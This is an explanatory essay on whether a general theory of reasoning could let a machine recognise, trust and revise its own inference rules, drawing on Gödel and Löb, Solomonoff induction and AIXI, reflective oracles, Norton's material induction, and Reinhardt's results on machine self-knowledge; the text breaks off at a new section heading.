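# Whether a general theory of reasoning would let a machine understand and revise its own inference rules

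## The question and the concepts it needs

People and computer programs use inference rules to draw new conclusions from what they already accept. From "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining", one may conclude "the street is wet". The rule used here, which logicians call modus ponens, allows the step from A and "A implies B" to B, whatever A and B are about. A general theory of reasoning would be a single account, precise enough to apply, of which inferences any reasoner should draw from given information.

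Suppose someone found a general theory of reasoning and gave it to a capable machine. Could the machine recognise that the theory covers its own inference rules, trust what the theory implies about them, and change itself accordingly?

In *My Kind of Reflection*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky traces his interest in this question to the practical problem of designing a machine that rewrites its own source code. If such a machine learns from experience, it may come to consider changing the part of itself that does the learning, and it can judge that change only with its present reasoning. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), explain why this difficulty is not limited to one design. Someone playing a video game can leave himself out of his picture of the game because nothing in the game can alter him. But an agent that is part of the world it acts on is made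 of parts it can change, so it has to form some view of what it will be like afterwards. Programs of roughly this kind already exist, including the coding agents that edit their own codebases, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*.

### Five claims

To answer yes is to accept five claims:

1. A general theory of reasoning exists.
2. A machine can learn it and identify its own inference rules as a case of it.
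3. The machine can trust what the theory implies about those rules.
4. The theory recommends itself, or else some definite improvement.
5. The machine can put that verdict into effect.

Any of these can fail even if the ones before it hold. There may be no general theory of reasoning, only a collection of methods that each suit one kind of problem. If a general theory exists, a machine might master it without knowing which rules it uses itself, much as most fluent English speakers cannot state the rule that makes them say "big red house" rather than "red big house". A machine that knows its rules may still be unable to establish that they are reliable. For agents that build later versions of themselves with the same axioms, LessWrong's *tiling agents* ties trust to the demanding standard of a formal proof that whatever those versions conclude will be true.

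The theory might also rank some other method above itself, or give no definite answer. A method that picks itself is reflectively consistent, but Yudkowsky warns against treating this as strong evidence that the method is correct. If someone draws a city map from imagination and copies it four times, all five maps will agree perfectly and still be wrong.

Finally, a machine might reach the right verdict about its rules and carry on exactly as before. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith addressed this problem early on, in work on programming languages. His *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984) argues that to reason about itself, a program needs more than a way of referring to itself. It also needs an account of itself, a two-way causal link between that account and the running program, and a vantage point far enough back to bring the program into view without losing the detail.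 Smith's example is a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. A general description of himself would not help him. He needs to know what he was doing when he capsized, and his conclusions have to change how he paddles.

Smith built a language, 3-Lisp, in which a running program can obtain a description of its current state and act on it. He also pointed out that self-reference in mathematics involves no causation, because mathematical systems do not run. A formal system can therefore contain a perfect description of its own rules and prove a good deal about them without changing what any machine does.

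The word "theory" is also ambiguous. A descriptive theory of a machine's reasoning states which inferences the machine draws, and a normative theory states which ones it should draw. Logic has mostly been normative. *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) describes it as the study of valid reasoning and lists Aristotle's syllogisms as rules to follow in thinking and debate generally. The two kinds of theory differ when a machine reasons badly. For example, a complete description of a program that adds incorrectly will predict sums that are wrong by the rules of arithmetic.

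A general theory of reasoning is normative, so a machine cannot learn from it alone what its own rules are. The machine also needs a description of those rules to compare with the theory. Finding that the rules fall short of the theory would be more useful than finding that they conform to it. But if the description is wrong, the machine will be evaluating rules it does not have, even if the theory is good.

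### Formal systems and statements about proofs

The most precise results about self-trust concern formal systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms and inference rules for which a mechanical procedure can tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can therefore check a proof, even one that was very hard to find.

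A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. Inconsistency is worse than ordinary error because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. An inconsistent system therefore proves everything it can express, so its proofs don't help distinguish true statements from false ones.

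Peano arithmetic is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. A handful of its axioms govern zero, the operation of adding one, addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction: if zero has some property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but a program can easily recognise them.

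This language has no symbols for proofs or programs. Kurt Gödel's method, published in 1931, brings them in by coding them as numbers. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2, the statement "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. One way to pack a sequence into a single number is to use its members as exponents of successive primes, which here gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the statement. A proof is a sequence of statements, so it can be given a number in the same way, and so can the source code of a program. Many other codings would work, as long as a mechanical procedure can turn text into numbers and back.

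Checking a proof now amounts to a calculation. "The number x codes a proof of the statement with code y" is a relation between two numbers, and for any particular x and y, Peano arithmetic can prove that it holds or that it does not. Putting "there exists an x" in front expresses "some number codes a proof of A" inside the system. Logicians call the resulting formula the provability predicate and abbreviate it □A. A and □A are different statements. If A is about even numbers, □A is about the existence of a number, probably enormous, that codes a proof of A.

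Whenever Peano arithmetic proves A, it also proves □A, because it can verify the proof of A. But when it does not prove A, it does not necessarily prove "not □A", as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows. Peano arithmetic can express its own consistency as "not □(0 = 1)", which means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. By the theorem, if a formal system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, as Peano arithmetic does, then it does not prove its own consistency.

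One consequence is that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove that any particular statement is unprovable in Peano arithmetic. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that even one is unprovable would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

The theorem is narrower than its reputation suggests. It limits what a system can prove about itself, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, it does not rule out a conclusive argument for the system's consistency by other means. It also depends on how the system describes its own proofs. The logician J. Barkley Rosser devised a predicate under which a proof of A counts only if no smaller number codes a proof of "not A". If the system is consistent, this predicate picks out the same theorems as the ordinary one, yet the system can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. Two descriptions can therefore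 fit the same rules equally well but differ in what they let the system prove. This complicates any plan in which a machine learns about itself through a self-description.

### A small reasoner and three proposed changes

Suppose someone proposes a change to a reasoner that has the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms of logic, and modus ponens as its only inference rule. This is about the simplest reasoner that can describe its own proofs.

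One proposal is a shortcut: from "A implies B" and "B implies C", infer "A implies C". The reasoner can already get there. With an arrow for "implies", and with A → B and B → C in hand, one route is:

1. (B → C) → (A → (B → C)), an axiom of logic
2. A → (B → C), by modus ponens
3. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)), an axiom of logic
4. (A → B) → (A → C), by modus ponens
5. A → C, by modus ponens

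The shortcut replaces five lines with one. Since the same five lines work for any A, B and C, every proof that uses the shortcut can be mechanically expanded into one that does not, so the new rule adds no theorems. The reasoner would need to know only this to approve the rule. Peano arithmetic can prove that the expansion always succeeds, because it is a routine operation on coded proofs. The reasoner does not need to know that its old rules are sound, because the shortcut would not make unsound rules any worse.

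Milawa is a working program that makes changes of this kind. It is a theorem prover, a program that builds and checks formal proofs, and it starts with a checker that accepts only proofs written out in full. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes when a user may install a more powerful checker. The user must first give a proof, accepted by the current checker, that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a statement, there is a full proof of the same statement that the original checker would accept. Repeating this process brings Milawa to what its developers call level 11, where a single step can stand for a whole series of proof tactics.

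The condition compares two checkers but doesn't establish that either proves only true statements. Davis and Myreen addressed this using a prover outside Milawa, HOL4. They had to show separately that Milawa's logic is sound, that the source code is faithful to the logic, and that the underlying software executes the source code correctly, because a sound logic doesn't guarantee that a machine follows it.

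A second proposed rule is faulty. It runs modus ponens backwards, inferring A from "A implies B" and B. Let A be "6 is divisible by 4" and B be "6 is even". The reasoner can prove that if 6 is divisible by 4 then 6 is even, and it can prove that 6 is even. The new rule then lets it infer that 6 is divisible by 4, which it can already prove is false. The same rule can be used to derive any statement. For any A, including 0 = 1, the reasoner can prove "A implies 0 = 0", because 0 = 0 holds whether or not A does. The faulty rule then yields A, so every statement becomes a theorem.

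The reasoner needs only one counterexample to reject this rule, and can find it with a little arithmetic. Other faults are harder to find. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, a survey of how designers extend such programs, warns that additions which look "obviously sound" frequently turn out not to be. Failing to find a counterexample is therefore weak evidence for a rule, much weaker than the general argument that supports the shortcut. Outside mathematics, though, reasoning similar to the faulty rule can be sound. If A implies B, then learning B can make A more probable and never makes it less so, which is part of how a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. A general theory of reasoning would have to reject the rule as a form of proof but keep something like it for weighing evidence.

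The last proposal is to add the reflection schema, which consists of the axiom □A → A ("if my system proves A, then A") for every statement A. This looks like the most harmless of the proposed changes, because it states that the reasoner's proofs are reliable, which anyone who relies on a proof seems to assume already.

Unlike the shortcut, the schema adds theorems. If A is the statement 0 = 1, the new axiom is "if my system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The reasoner can prove that 0 is not 1, so it can conclude that its original system does not prove 0 = 1. This means that the original system is consistent, which, by Gödel's theorem, the system could not prove itself if it is consistent.

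To know that the additions are true, the reasoner would need to know that its original system is sound. Harrison gives an example of why consistency is not enough. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", so adding that axiom produces a consistent system. But adding a reflection schema for this enlarged system leads to a contradiction. The schema implies that the enlarged system is consistent, while the false axiom implies that it is inconsistent, because it contains Peano arithmetic. A sound system would remain consistent if it were given its own reflection schema.

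Someone looking at Peano arithmetic from outside has decent grounds for thinking it sound, because the axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers and modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood. The small reasoner cannot repeat that argument, because its language has no formula that picks out the true statements of arithmetic. In 1955, Martin Löb published a theorem about which instances of the schema the reasoner can prove unaided. Gödel's theorem leaves open whether it may reasonably accept the others without proof.

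## Whether one general theory of reasoning exists

Deductive logic is the oldest candidate, and its rules apply to any subject. But in the 1980s the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that logic is a theory of what follows from what, not of what people should believe. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that rain makes the street wet, but then sees a dry street. Logic shows that at least one of her beliefs is false, but no rule of logic determines whether she should stop believing that it is raining, that rain makes the street wet, or that she can trust her eyesight.

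Harman also pointed out that every belief has endless consequences, most of them worthless. "It is raining" implies "it is raining or Paris is in Peru", and a reasoner who tried to draw all such conclusions would have no time for anything else. A person who discovers that two of her beliefs contradict each other should look for the mistake, although she could validly infer from them that Paris is in Peru.

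Bayesian probability theory fills much of this gap. A Bayesian reasoner holds each statement with a degree of belief between 0 and 1. On learning some evidence E, it changes its belief in a hypothesis H to

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The dry street now lowers the probability of rain by a definite amount, which depends on how often streets stay dry in the rain.

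The formula needs a starting value for P(H), called the prior, and does not supply one. Two reasoners who watch a coin land heads ten times can therefore disagree about the next toss. One began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and now gives heads a probability of 11/12. The other began by treating every sequence of tosses as equally likely, and will still give heads a probability of 1/2 after a million heads in a row. Both have obeyed the laws of probability. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the established view among Bayesians is that no prior suits all circumstances. Similarly, every machine learning algorithm carries assumptions that make it succeed on some problems and fail on others.

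Bayesian theory also assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* relaxes this idealisation with a computable way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant for every problem. Write the data as a string of bits, x, and consider all the programs that could have produced it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Solomonoff's prior gives x the probability

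M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. (If the first 50 bits of a program already produce x, longer versions of it add nothing to the sum.) M(x) is also the chance that the machine would print x, possibly followed by more, if someone chose its program by tossing a coin for each bit.

The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 on the end. Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 17-bit program prints 01010101 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−17), a ratio of 128 to 1. If these were the only programs, the next bit would be 0 with probability 128/129. But the longer program stays in the sum, and if the next bit is 1, the shorter one drops out.

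This prior is attractive mainly because its predictions provably converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, if the data come from a computable process, including one that involves chance.

Many people also see the formula as a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the formula's convergence. The proof of convergence requires only that the prior give every computable hypothesis some positive weight, and the same family of priors can be defined without reference to program length. Length also depends on the choice of universal machine, so a program that takes 10 bits on one machine might take 10,000 on another. For any particular string, one can choose two machines that make the ratio between the string's probabilities under them as large as one likes.

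Solomonoff induction only makes predictions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to action with AIXI, an ideal agent that chooses actions based on the observations and rewards it receives. AIXI considers every program that could be its environment, discards those that conflict with its history, and weights the rest by length as before. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will choose its later actions in the same way. Whoever supplies the rewards decides what is worth pursuing.

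### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that nobody could use a universal method of this kind. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's project of an inductive logic, but his argument applies to any predictor that a computer can run.

For any program that reads a string of bits and outputs a probability that the next bit is 1, we can construct a string on which it never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. At each step, we run the program on the string so far, then add a 0 if it gives 1 a probability above 1/2 and a 1 otherwise. The program never learns the string's pattern, but this procedure is itself a program, so a second predictor that ran it would get every bit right.

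After seeing k ones in n bits, the first of the two coin-watchers gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. At the start this is 1/2, so the procedure writes 1. The probability rises to 2/3, so the procedure writes 0. The probability then returns to 1/2, so the next bit is 1, and rises to 3/5, so the bit after that is 0. The result is 101010…, a simple pattern that this predictor will never detect. Someone could add a detector for alternating bits, but the improved predictor is also a program, so the same procedure yields a new string that defeats it.

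No computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction does succeed on all of them, so no program can carry it out exactly.

A program can approximate M(x) by running all possible programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p prints x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). But a prediction is the ratio of two such totals, and that ratio can rise or fall, so a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. A quantity is limit-computable if some program's guesses converge to it, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Solomonoff's predictions are limit-computable. But Sterkenburg shows that accepting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods gains nothing, because a version of Putnam's argument then rules out a universal predictor for that larger class, and for every class further up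 the standard hierarchy.

Anyone who acts on a forecast must stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the calculation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, which will fail to predict some computable sequence. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is also weak, because Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation for a suitable choice of universal machine and time limit.

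In 2025 Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of a simple neural network at random and looked at which functions it computed. Simple functions turned up far more often than complicated ones. Their probabilities roughly followed 2^(−K), where K is the length of the function's description after standard compression. This closely resembles Solomonoff's formula, but Sterkenburg argues that the finding identifies one bias of one kind of network, and that the useful next step is to find out which data this bias suits.

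Putnam's argument is also limited, because producing the string that defeats a predictor requires running the predictor, which takes its code and somewhat more computing power than it has. Weather isn't produced this way, but an opponent with a machine's source code could produce such a string, and so could a later version of the same machine.

Restricting hypotheses to programs creates a further problem. In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, imagines aliens who sell boxes that solve the halting problem. Such a box would determine whether any given program ever stops, and no program can do this in every case. Scientists test a sample box in every way they can and find no fault. A sensible person would give the aliens' claim some small probability, but Solomonoff induction gives it none. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff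 Induction* generalises the point using Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal system cannot define truth for its own statements. Whatever formal language the hypotheses use, none of them could describe a device that reliably identified the true statements of that language. One reply in the discussion there was to assume that physics contains no such device. That seems a reasonable assumption for an engineer, but a universal theory was supposed to work without assumptions about the world.

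### A world that contains the reasoner

AIXI also has no hypothesis that describes a world containing AIXI, because its hypotheses are all programs and no program can do what AIXI does. AIXI is not even limit-computable, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). A variant called Self-AIXI models its own behaviour but still treats itself as separate from its environment.

Much simpler reasoners run into the same difficulty. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, discuss a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better in any single round by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some round t, which may never come, or until its opponent defects, and will then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about t, the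 best response is a policy of the same kind, so two such players can be right about each other. But if they also consider it possible that the other plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, their best response is no longer among the policies they consider. Each then faces an opponent it has ruled out. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything in its environment.

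Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. Each query is a question about whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output. For a program that always gives an output, the oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

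That last provision prevents a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. If the oracle answers yes 60% of the time, the program outputs 1 only 40% of the time, so the oracle should have answered no every time. The only consistent policy is to answer yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed.

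This program is a small version of Putnam's construction. Putnam's procedure works because it can turn any forecast, including 50%, into a definite bit that the forecaster did not expect. With a reflective oracle, the program's output is random, so a forecast of 50% is correct.

Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and also the best policies for agents who reason about that class. An agent's hypotheses can then include worlds containing other agents as sophisticated as itself.

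The repair requires a reflective oracle, which no program can compute exactly. At least one such oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate it, though again with no way to tell how close the approximation is. Many different reflective oracles exist, and all the agents have to use the same one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) concedes that this assumption is hard to justify in general, but suggests that it may be more reasonable for the parts of a single mind. Even an agent that has the right hypothesis on its list may still never learn to act well. Where one wrong move can do permanent damage, a Bayesian agent may avoid the experiments that would correct its prior.

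### Whether induction has any universal rule

The philosopher of science John D. Norton thinks the search for a universal rule of induction is misguided. According to his material theory of induction, facts about the particular subject of an inductive inference are what justify it. He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all do. The inference about bismuth is strong because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point, but the inference about wax is weak because "wax" covers many different mixtures. A rule based only on the form of an inference would have to treat the two alike.

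Norton adds a formal argument in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*. It concerns calculi that determine how strongly one statement supports another from their deductive relations alone. If we know only that a ball is either red or not red, the two cases look alike, which suggests a strength of 1/2 for each. Splitting "not red" into "blue" and "some other colour" gives three cases that look alike, which suggests 1/3 for each. Deductive relations give no reason to prefer one way of dividing the possibilities, or to stop dividing. Norton proves that the strengths do not stabilise as the division gets finer, unless the calculus is a trivial one in which they all approach a single value.

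A Bayesian can accept this and still claim to have a universal rule. The updating formula is the same for bismuth and wax, and the chemistry enters through the prior. But a Bayesian who says this concedes most of what Norton wants, because the difference between good and bad inferences then comes from the prior.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives a better reply by making a weaker claim. He defends induction by arguing that a method can be optimal among the available alternatives, even if nobody can guarantee that it will succeed. Sterkenburg sets out a theorem of this kind for a pool of predictors that assign probabilities to each bit of a sequence. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that came up incurs a loss of −log₂ q, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2. Each predictor has a starting weight, and the weights add up to 1. The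 method forecasts with the weighted average of the predictors' probabilities. After each bit, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. On every possible sequence, the method's total loss exceeds that of any predictor i by at most −log₂ wᵢ, where wᵢ is that predictor's starting weight.

The combined method gives a whole sequence the weighted sum of the probabilities that its members give it, which is at least wᵢ times the probability from predictor i. Taking logarithms proves the bound. With 1,024 predictors of equal weight, the combined method's total loss is at most 10 bits more than the best predictor's, however long the sequence is.

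This rule and its justification are general and assume nothing about chemistry or any other subject. The rule is also consistent with Putnam's argument. Someone can still build a sequence that defeats the combined forecast, but no predictor in the pool will do much better on it. The theorem doesn't explain where good predictors come from, and if the whole pool is bad, the guarantee is of little use. Including every computable predictor in the pool would solve that problem but make the combined method incomputable.

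Norton's theory has a similar gap. Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element share a melting point, so that induction needed a further fact to justify it. If they learned that fact by induction too, it needed another, and so on. The two views are therefore closer than they look. A reasoner can use one rule to weigh rival methods in every subject, but it has to get the methods from knowledge of particular subjects.

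### Momentum or fitness

A theory of reasoning could be compact and precise enough to cover most of what matters without being universal. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether reasoning is more like momentum or biological fitness. Momentum has an exact equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but nobody can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that reasoning is like momentum "realism about rationality". He was sceptical of it, partly because human minds and neural networks both look so messy.

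Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but saw this as no reason to stop looking for a theory. Biologists cannot write an equation for the fitness of a given animal, but they have the theory of evolution, which explains a great deal about animals in general. Another researcher objected that people can build complicated things only on concepts that give very precise predictions. Someone studying how antidepressants work, for example, would learn more from animals that take them than from the concept of fitness. Demski answered that biologists had built the substantial theory of kin selection on fitness. He added that confidence in computer security usually comes from an argument with few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and does not require an exact model of the attacker.

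Ngo then restated his doubt, suggesting that one mind can be more intelligent than another even if there is no such thing as perfect rationality, just as one animal can be fitter than another although "perfect fitness" makes no sense. Demski partly agreed. Putnam's argument partly supports this version of the doubt, since every computable predictor does badly on some sequence that another computable predictor gets entirely right. But the argument counts against a perfect predictor and does not rule out a precise theory of how limited reasoners improve.

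In a comment on Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay defending mathematical research on the nature of agents, Ngo wrote that his position had shifted dramatically over the previous few years and was now very close to the view he had criticised. He now thinks that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gave no argument in the comment, so his change of mind is weak evidence by itself.

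Alex_Altair compares the research to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out without running experiments. A critic replied that computation may be neater to formalise than most everyday concepts, which would make it a poor guide to whether agency can be formalised. Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, said he had expected language models to predict data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution reasonably well without extra training, and apparently they do. This suggests that the theory captures something about real learners, though a general preference for simple patterns might be enough to explain the result.

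In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led work on AI safety research at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, assessed research that aimed at a complete and principled description of reasoning and decision-making. His doubts were mostly about its usefulness. He had found no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker recommendation. He put the chance that the research would prove very helpful for building safe AI at around 10%, and had more hope for systems that learn to reason from human examples. The leading systems of 2026 grew out of training on human text, and nobody derived them from a complete theory, which bears out his expectation about engineering. But a theory of reasoning could be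 correct without being much use for building a reasoner.

### Asking what good reasoning is

People arrived at all these candidates by asking what good reasoning is, proposing answers, finding faults in them and trying again. None of the candidates describes this process. Nothing in AIXI's definition, for example, corresponds to asking whether AIXI is the right design. Dai, who proposed the alien boxes, holds that a full theory would have to cover this process as well. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes how he came to this view, starting with an interest in science that led him to the philosophy of science, then to probability theory and Solomonoff's prior, and then to decision theory. Decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so he began to ask what doing philosophy consists of.

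In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Dai contrasts two ways to make a machine able to do philosophy. In the "white-box" approach, people come to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. In the "black-box" approach, the machine uses the minds of human philosophers as a component, and its builders never learn what doing philosophy consists of. Dai considers the black-box approach risky because it is hard for people to test or debug what they don't understand. Some black-box designs would also need enormous power before they could answer their first philosophical question, and might do harm in the meantime. He thinks the white-box approach may be the most promising, but sees no clear way to begin.

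A machine might instead learn philosophy from examples of people doing it. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* gives reasons to doubt this. It models a philosopher as someone who proposes ideas and arguments, evaluates them, and undergoes hidden changes that affect how she will propose and evaluate in future. Dai found it plausible that machine learning could capture the evaluation. He thought there was too little training data for the proposals, and the hidden changes leave no direct record. Language models have since trained on a large amount of published philosophy, which eases the shortage of examples, but a published argument still omits most of what changed in its author's mind as the argument developed.

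Dai also compares philosophy to a machine that can keep revising its answer. The machine solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer never knows whether it will revise that answer again. Solomonoff's predictions and reflective oracles have the same drawback. If the comparison is right, an algorithm for philosophy might exist without its users ever knowing when to rely on the result.

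There may also be nothing to formalise. Conor Leahy, who runs an AI company, suggested in reply to Dai that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, any more than there are correct preferences, and that people become less confused by testing their ideas against the world. Dai agreed that this was possible and wished more people would study it.

### What a machine could apply to itself

A machine can use a general theory to judge its own rules only if it can compute what the theory implies about them, or approximate it with some idea of the error, before it has to act. Convergence in the limit is not enough, because the machine might change its source code on the basis of its current estimate and never run the further calculation that would have reversed that estimate.

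The theory must also cover the machine that uses it. The theorem about pooled predictors partly meets this requirement, because it holds for every sequence, including one that depends on the machine's own forecasts. But it compares the predictors only on the sequence that actually occurred. If the machine had followed a different predictor, it might have acted differently and seen different data. A machine deciding whether to replace its rules needs to know what would happen under the new ones, which the theorem does not show.

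Peano arithmetic meets both requirements within its narrow field, because its proofs can be checked and its language can describe them. The small reasoner that received three proposed changes can therefore at least state the question of whether its own rules are reliable.

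## Whether a machine can know which rules it runs on

A machine may know that some program generates everything it knows without knowing which program, just as a woman may know that she has a blood type without knowing which one. Knowing exactly which program it runs would be additional knowledge, as would knowing that everything it knows is true, a property called factivity.

To judge its own rules by a general theory of reasoning, a machine seems to need to know which rules it has, so that it can compare them with the theory, and to know that they are reliable, because it uses them to make the comparison. Logicians have proved that, under some natural assumptions, no machine can know both things about itself.

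### A program with its own source code

MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 11* presents a puzzle that seems to show that a machine cannot contain a complete description of itself. A factory that makes cars must be more complex than a car, because it contains the instructions for building a car as well as the robots that follow them. By the same reasoning, a factory that made copies of itself would have to be more complex than itself.

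But living things reproduce, and a program can do something similar in two lines. This example in the language Python, from the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, prints its own text exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name s. The second prints that text, replacing the marker %r with a quoted copy of the text. (The symbol \n starts a new line, and %% prints as a single %.) The program uses the stored text twice, once as the wording to print and once as a quotation inside it. The same trick works in English: *Print the next phrase twice, with quotation marks the second time: "Print the next phrase twice, with quotation marks the second time:"*. Anyone who obeys this instruction will write out the whole instruction.

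Stephen Kleene proved a general version, the recursion theorem, in 1938. For any program M that reads the text of a program along with some other input, the theorem guarantees a program Q that does whatever M would do if given Q's text. For example, if M counts the characters in a program's text, Q prints its own length.

Q works in three stages. The first writes down the text of the other two. The second reads that text, reconstructs the first stage (an instruction to write exactly that text), and joins the pieces into the full text of Q. The third stage, M, can then use the full text. A programmer can therefore put the instruction "obtain your own source code" into any program.

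A program with access to its own code cannot always predict what it will do. Like the earlier program that queried an oracle about its own output, it can give its code to any supposed predictor of programs and then do the opposite of the prediction. This shows that the predictor fails, but the program still has access to its code.

The recursion theorem also limits automatic rewriting. According to a derivation from MIT OpenCourseWare, any mechanical procedure that turns programs into other programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

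### A language for what a machine knows

A machine could have its source code in a file without knowing that the code is its own. Logicians express this difference in epistemic arithmetic, which Stewart Shapiro introduced in 1985. It extends the language of Peano arithmetic with an operator K, so that KA means "I know A".

We can describe what a machine knows without deciding whether machines have minds. In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2018), Samuel Alexander suggests that we imagine asking a machine to list everything it knows that can be expressed in a given language. The list might include "1 + 1 = 2" and "I know that 1 + 1 = 2", and it might never end. "The machine knows A" then means that A eventually appears on the list, and the machine's code is any program that produces the same list.

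A machine is factive if every sentence it lists is true. A machine that lists nothing is therefore factive, while one that lists every sentence is not, because its list includes 0 = 1. A machine that lists exactly what Peano arithmetic proves is factive but does not know that it is, because its list does not contain "if I know A, then A" for every A.

Epistemic arithmetic assumes four principles about a knower:

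- **Logic:** KA, whenever A is true by logic alone.
- **Consequence:** K(A → B) → (KA → KB). A knower who knows that A implies B, and knows A, also knows B.
- **Factivity:** KA → A. Whatever the knower knows is true.
- **Introspection:** KA → KKA. If the knower knows A, it knows that it knows A.

The knower also knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic and these four principles. In particular, it knows that whatever it knows is true (factivity), so K(KA → A) holds for every A. This assumption seems modest, since philosophers usually treat truth as part of what "know" means.

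### Why knowing both leads to a contradiction

In the 1980s William Reinhardt showed that a machine satisfying these principles cannot also know its own code. Suppose it knows that its code is program 5000. For every A, it then knows that "I know A" is true exactly when program 5000 lists A. It can reason as follows:

1. If I know that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, because whatever I know is true.
2. But 0 is not 1, so I do not know that 0 = 1.
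3. Program 5000 lists exactly what I know, so it never lists 0 = 1.

Line 3 is a statement of arithmetic about one particular program, and it means that the machine's own reasoning is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The machine's knowledge must therefore be inconsistent, so some of it is false, which contradicts factivity.

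A machine would have to stop at line 2 if it did not know its code, because it could not turn a statement about "I" into a statement about a program. If it knew its code but not its factivity, it could not start at line 1. Running program 5000 for a billion steps without seeing 0 = 1 would not rule out 0 = 1 appearing later.

Alexander gives a more direct proof. A technique closely related to the self-printing program produces a sentence G that is true exactly when program 5000 never lists G. The machine can reason that if G were false, program 5000 would list G, so "I" would know G, so G would be true. G must therefore be true. The machine has now proved G from things it knows, so G is on its list. But program 5000 produces that list, and G is true only if program 5000 never lists it.

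The machine has to know that it is factive because its proof of G uses factivity as a premise. If it were factive without knowing it, someone else could use that fact to prove G, but the machine could not.

### Knowing that one is some machine

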